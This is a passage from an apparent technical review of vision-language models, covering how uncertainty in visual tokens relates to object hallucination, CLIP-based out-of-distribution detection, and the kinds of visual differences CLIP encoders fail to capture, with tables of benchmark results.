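In *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025) estimated the model's epistemic uncertainty on unaltered images. They switched off random units over many runs, much as ProbVLM does, but in the image encoder itself, and measured how much each patch's features varied. When they grouped patches by this variance, the groups with more variance were associated with more mentions of objects that weren't in the image, and a rank correlation test gave p-values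 below 0.05. This trend across groups doesn't show how well the variance could be used to identify such errors in a single description.

Their intervention is stronger evidence that uncertain features contribute to the errors:

1. Add tiny changes to the pixels, adjusted over about 100 steps to change the encoder's output as much as possible.
2. Mark the patches whose features change most in the early layers. These largely match the patches with high variance, and finding them is about five times faster.
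3. Stop the encoder's middle layers from attending to the marked patches.

Seo and colleagues report that this masking leads the system to mention fewer objects that aren't in the image, without changing the language model. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Reliability with Uncertainty-Guided Dropout Decoding* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to the encoder's output. It projects each patch's features into the space of words, estimates the epistemic uncertainty there, and masks the most uncertain patches from the language model.

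*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes hallucinated objects to overconfidence in irrelevant features when the connector maps image patches to words. This need not conflict with Seo's result, because a feature can be unstable inside the encoder and still be mapped to one word with high confidence.

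*SDCD* (2026) suggests a source of such features, reporting that encoders rely on local texture when the overall shape gives no reliable evidence. Disturbing the spatial arrangement of the image made the scores of objects that were really there drop quickly. A patch of fur-like carpet could therefore suggest a cat even when nothing in the picture is cat-shaped. *SHIELD* (2025) reports that encoders also overemphasize visual patterns that were frequent in pretraining.

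However, the encoder doesn't cause every mention of an absent object. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) separates two kinds of error by masking the image regions the language model attended to most when it wrote the object's name. If the name disappears from the new answer, the method attributes the error to visual uncertainty; if it stays, to context, such as earlier words in the answer. Uncertainty in the image features could help detect the first kind but probably not the second. *FaithSCAN* (2026), which trains a detector on several sources of uncertainty, found that visual uncertainty helped much more on some datasets and types of error than on others, and that it helped most with models whose vision was weak.

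Any such detector also needs to be compared with a very simple one. Objects mentioned late in a description are more often absent from the image, so *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that uses only a word's position. The table gives the AUROC for detecting absent objects, with averages over six open models.

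| Evidence | Average | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the word | 70.3% | 66.5% |
| How well the image patches predict the word | 76.2% | 69.1% |
| Position in the text | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Attention to the image | 81.3% | 79.3% |

Chen and colleagues found that a word's position in the generated text alone identifies mentions of absent objects almost as well as the best of the seven detectors they tested. They then deleted the sentences before an object's mention, which moved the word earlier, and compared this with replacing those sentences with neutral text. Position accounted for about 93% of the change that deletion caused in the score based on attention to the image. That score may therefore fail when absent objects appear early. Deng and colleagues evaluated CLIP similarity separately for the first sentence, the second and so on, so position cannot explain its success.

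These experiments also show that the problem persists in models newer than LLaVA-1.5. Of the objects the detectors had to judge, 23% were absent from the images for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, 21% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 15% for a small version of Gemma 4. All three models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Image features can also help decide which parts of an answer should count most when estimating its uncertainty. Hoche and colleagues compare the language model's next-token probabilities with and without the image. If removing the image hardly changes them, the token depends little on what the image shows. Their method gives more weight to the uncertainty of tokens that depend on the image, and it often, but not always, improved on the unweighted versions.

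### Generative models that help CLIP

Generative models can in turn help CLIP detect OOD images by supplying negative labels, as GPT-5.4 did for the mislabeled ImageNet photos. A model that also takes images as input can first process example images of the known classes. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses LLaVA-1.5 this way in its MM-OOD method, which has two procedures.

For near-OOD images, MM-OOD picks the most typical photo of each known class, shows it to LLaVA-1.5 with the label, and asks for classes that look similar. One worked example in the prompt lists "gray wolf", "black stone" and "red panda" for "husky dog". For far-OOD images, such photos kept the suggestions too close to the known classes. MM-OOD therefore first asks for an unrelated label, generates a picture of it with Stable Diffusion, and shows that picture to LLaVA-1.5 to get the final label.

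CLIP then compares each image with the known and the suggested labels at a logit scale of 1. The detection score is the highest probability among the known labels minus a quarter of the highest probability among the suggested ones.

The near-OOD test used ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 in turn as the known classes, and the table gives the average FPR95. EOE, a 2024 method, prompts a language model for outlier labels without giving it any images.

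| Method | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| MCM | 7.4% |
| EOE | 6.7% |
| MM-OOD | 4.5% |
| True names of the OOD classes | 0.2% |

Access to the photos helped here, but the test is small and the method needs images of every known class. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels, MM-OOD had an FPR95 of 57% to 60%, less than one point better than EOE in each setting. In other papers, plain MCM had an FPR95 of about 43% on the same four collections, so the suggested labels seem to make detection worse at this scale. The largest cosine, which needs no generative model, also did slightly better than MM-OOD when the known classes were bird species or pet breeds.

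A diffusion model can help detect OOD images without any labels. In *Exploiting Diffusion Prior for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion to reconstruct ImageNet photos using their CLIP features. They treat a large difference between an image and its reconstruction as a sign that the image is OOD. They report an average FPR95 of 28.8% on the usual four collections, well below MCM's.

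The result deserves little weight. The paper describes its inputs as small grayscale images, which does not fit ImageNet's color photos, and its reported average for CoOp does not match the four numbers it summarizes. Even if the result is correct, other detectors that train on ImageNet photos do better, at below 20%. The idea also has a weakness, because Stable Diffusion learned from a huge range of web images and may reconstruct many unlisted objects well.

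### Objects, counts, relations and reasoning

A similarity score can detect an error only if it changes the image or text embedding enough. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for visual differences that barely change CLIP's image embedding. They collected pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. A typical pair might show the same kind of dog facing left in one photo and right in the other.

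The benchmark has 300 simple questions, two for each of 150 such pairs, and a pair counts as correct only if a model answers both correctly. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most 2023 models, including LLaVA-1.5, got fewer pairs right than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4V and Gemini did better but remained far behind people.

Tong and colleagues also tested contrastive models directly, with 15 image pairs for each of nine kinds of difference. To get a pair right, a model had to match both images to the right descriptions. The table shows how many pairs three of the models got right.

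| Kind of difference | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP | DFN ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and appearance | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| State or condition | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Viewpoint | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Physical structure | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Counts | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Orientation | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Position and relations | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Presence of a specific feature | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Written text | 1 | 3 | 2 |

With 15 pairs per row, a difference of one or two pairs is not meaningful, but the newer models improved clearly on state, viewpoint and physical structure and hardly at all on orientation, relations or text. The low scores for specific features also limit the claim that CLIP can detect absent things, since it may detect that a dog is missing but not that a collar is.

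Generative models built on CLIP mostly did poorly on the same kinds of difference that CLIP did poorly on, with a correlation above 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. This is limited evidence that the encoder matters, because there were only nine categories and some questions may be harder for any model. Stronger evidence is that adding DINOv2 features to LLaVA improved its answers on these pairs, although too large a share of DINOv2 features made it worse at following instructions.

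Liu and colleagues also examined these limits by scoring LLaVA-1.5 on six kinds of yes-or-no questions, before and after they repaired its encoder. They trained the language model once in full and once with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

| Subject of the question | Full, original | Full, repaired | LoRA, original | LoRA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of an object | 83.5 | 94.2 | 83.0 | 94.3 |
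| Attribute | 72.4 | 79.1 | 73.2 | 79.4 |
| State | 67.0 | 77.1 | 71.7 | 77.8 |
| Number | 78.7 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
| Action | 85.2 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| Relation | 57.4 | 64.3 | 56.5 | 63.4 |

The repair helped most with the existence of objects, the property its training captions varied. Relations improved by about seven points but remained by far the weakest category. Numbers improved by seven points in one training run and by less than one in the other, so that gain is not dependable.

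On a benchmark of open-ended questions, Deng and colleagues' guided decoding method beat greedy decoding in most categories, including object recognition and reading text, but it too did worse on spatial questions. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which CLIP-type encoders chose the correct spatial description, such as "left of" or "right of", 55% of the time, while people reached 98.8%. When the encoder's accuracy is this close to chance, guided decoding will replace correct spatial descriptions about as often as wrong ones.

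The argument that CLIP's similarity score misses mistakes in reasoning is based on how the score works, not on a direct measurement. Suppose a photo shows six chairs and two seated people, and the model writes that three chairs are free. Everything the sentence names is in the photo, but the subtraction is wrong. CLIP compresses the sentence into one vector and compares it with the image in a single step, so it cannot work out that the answer should be four.
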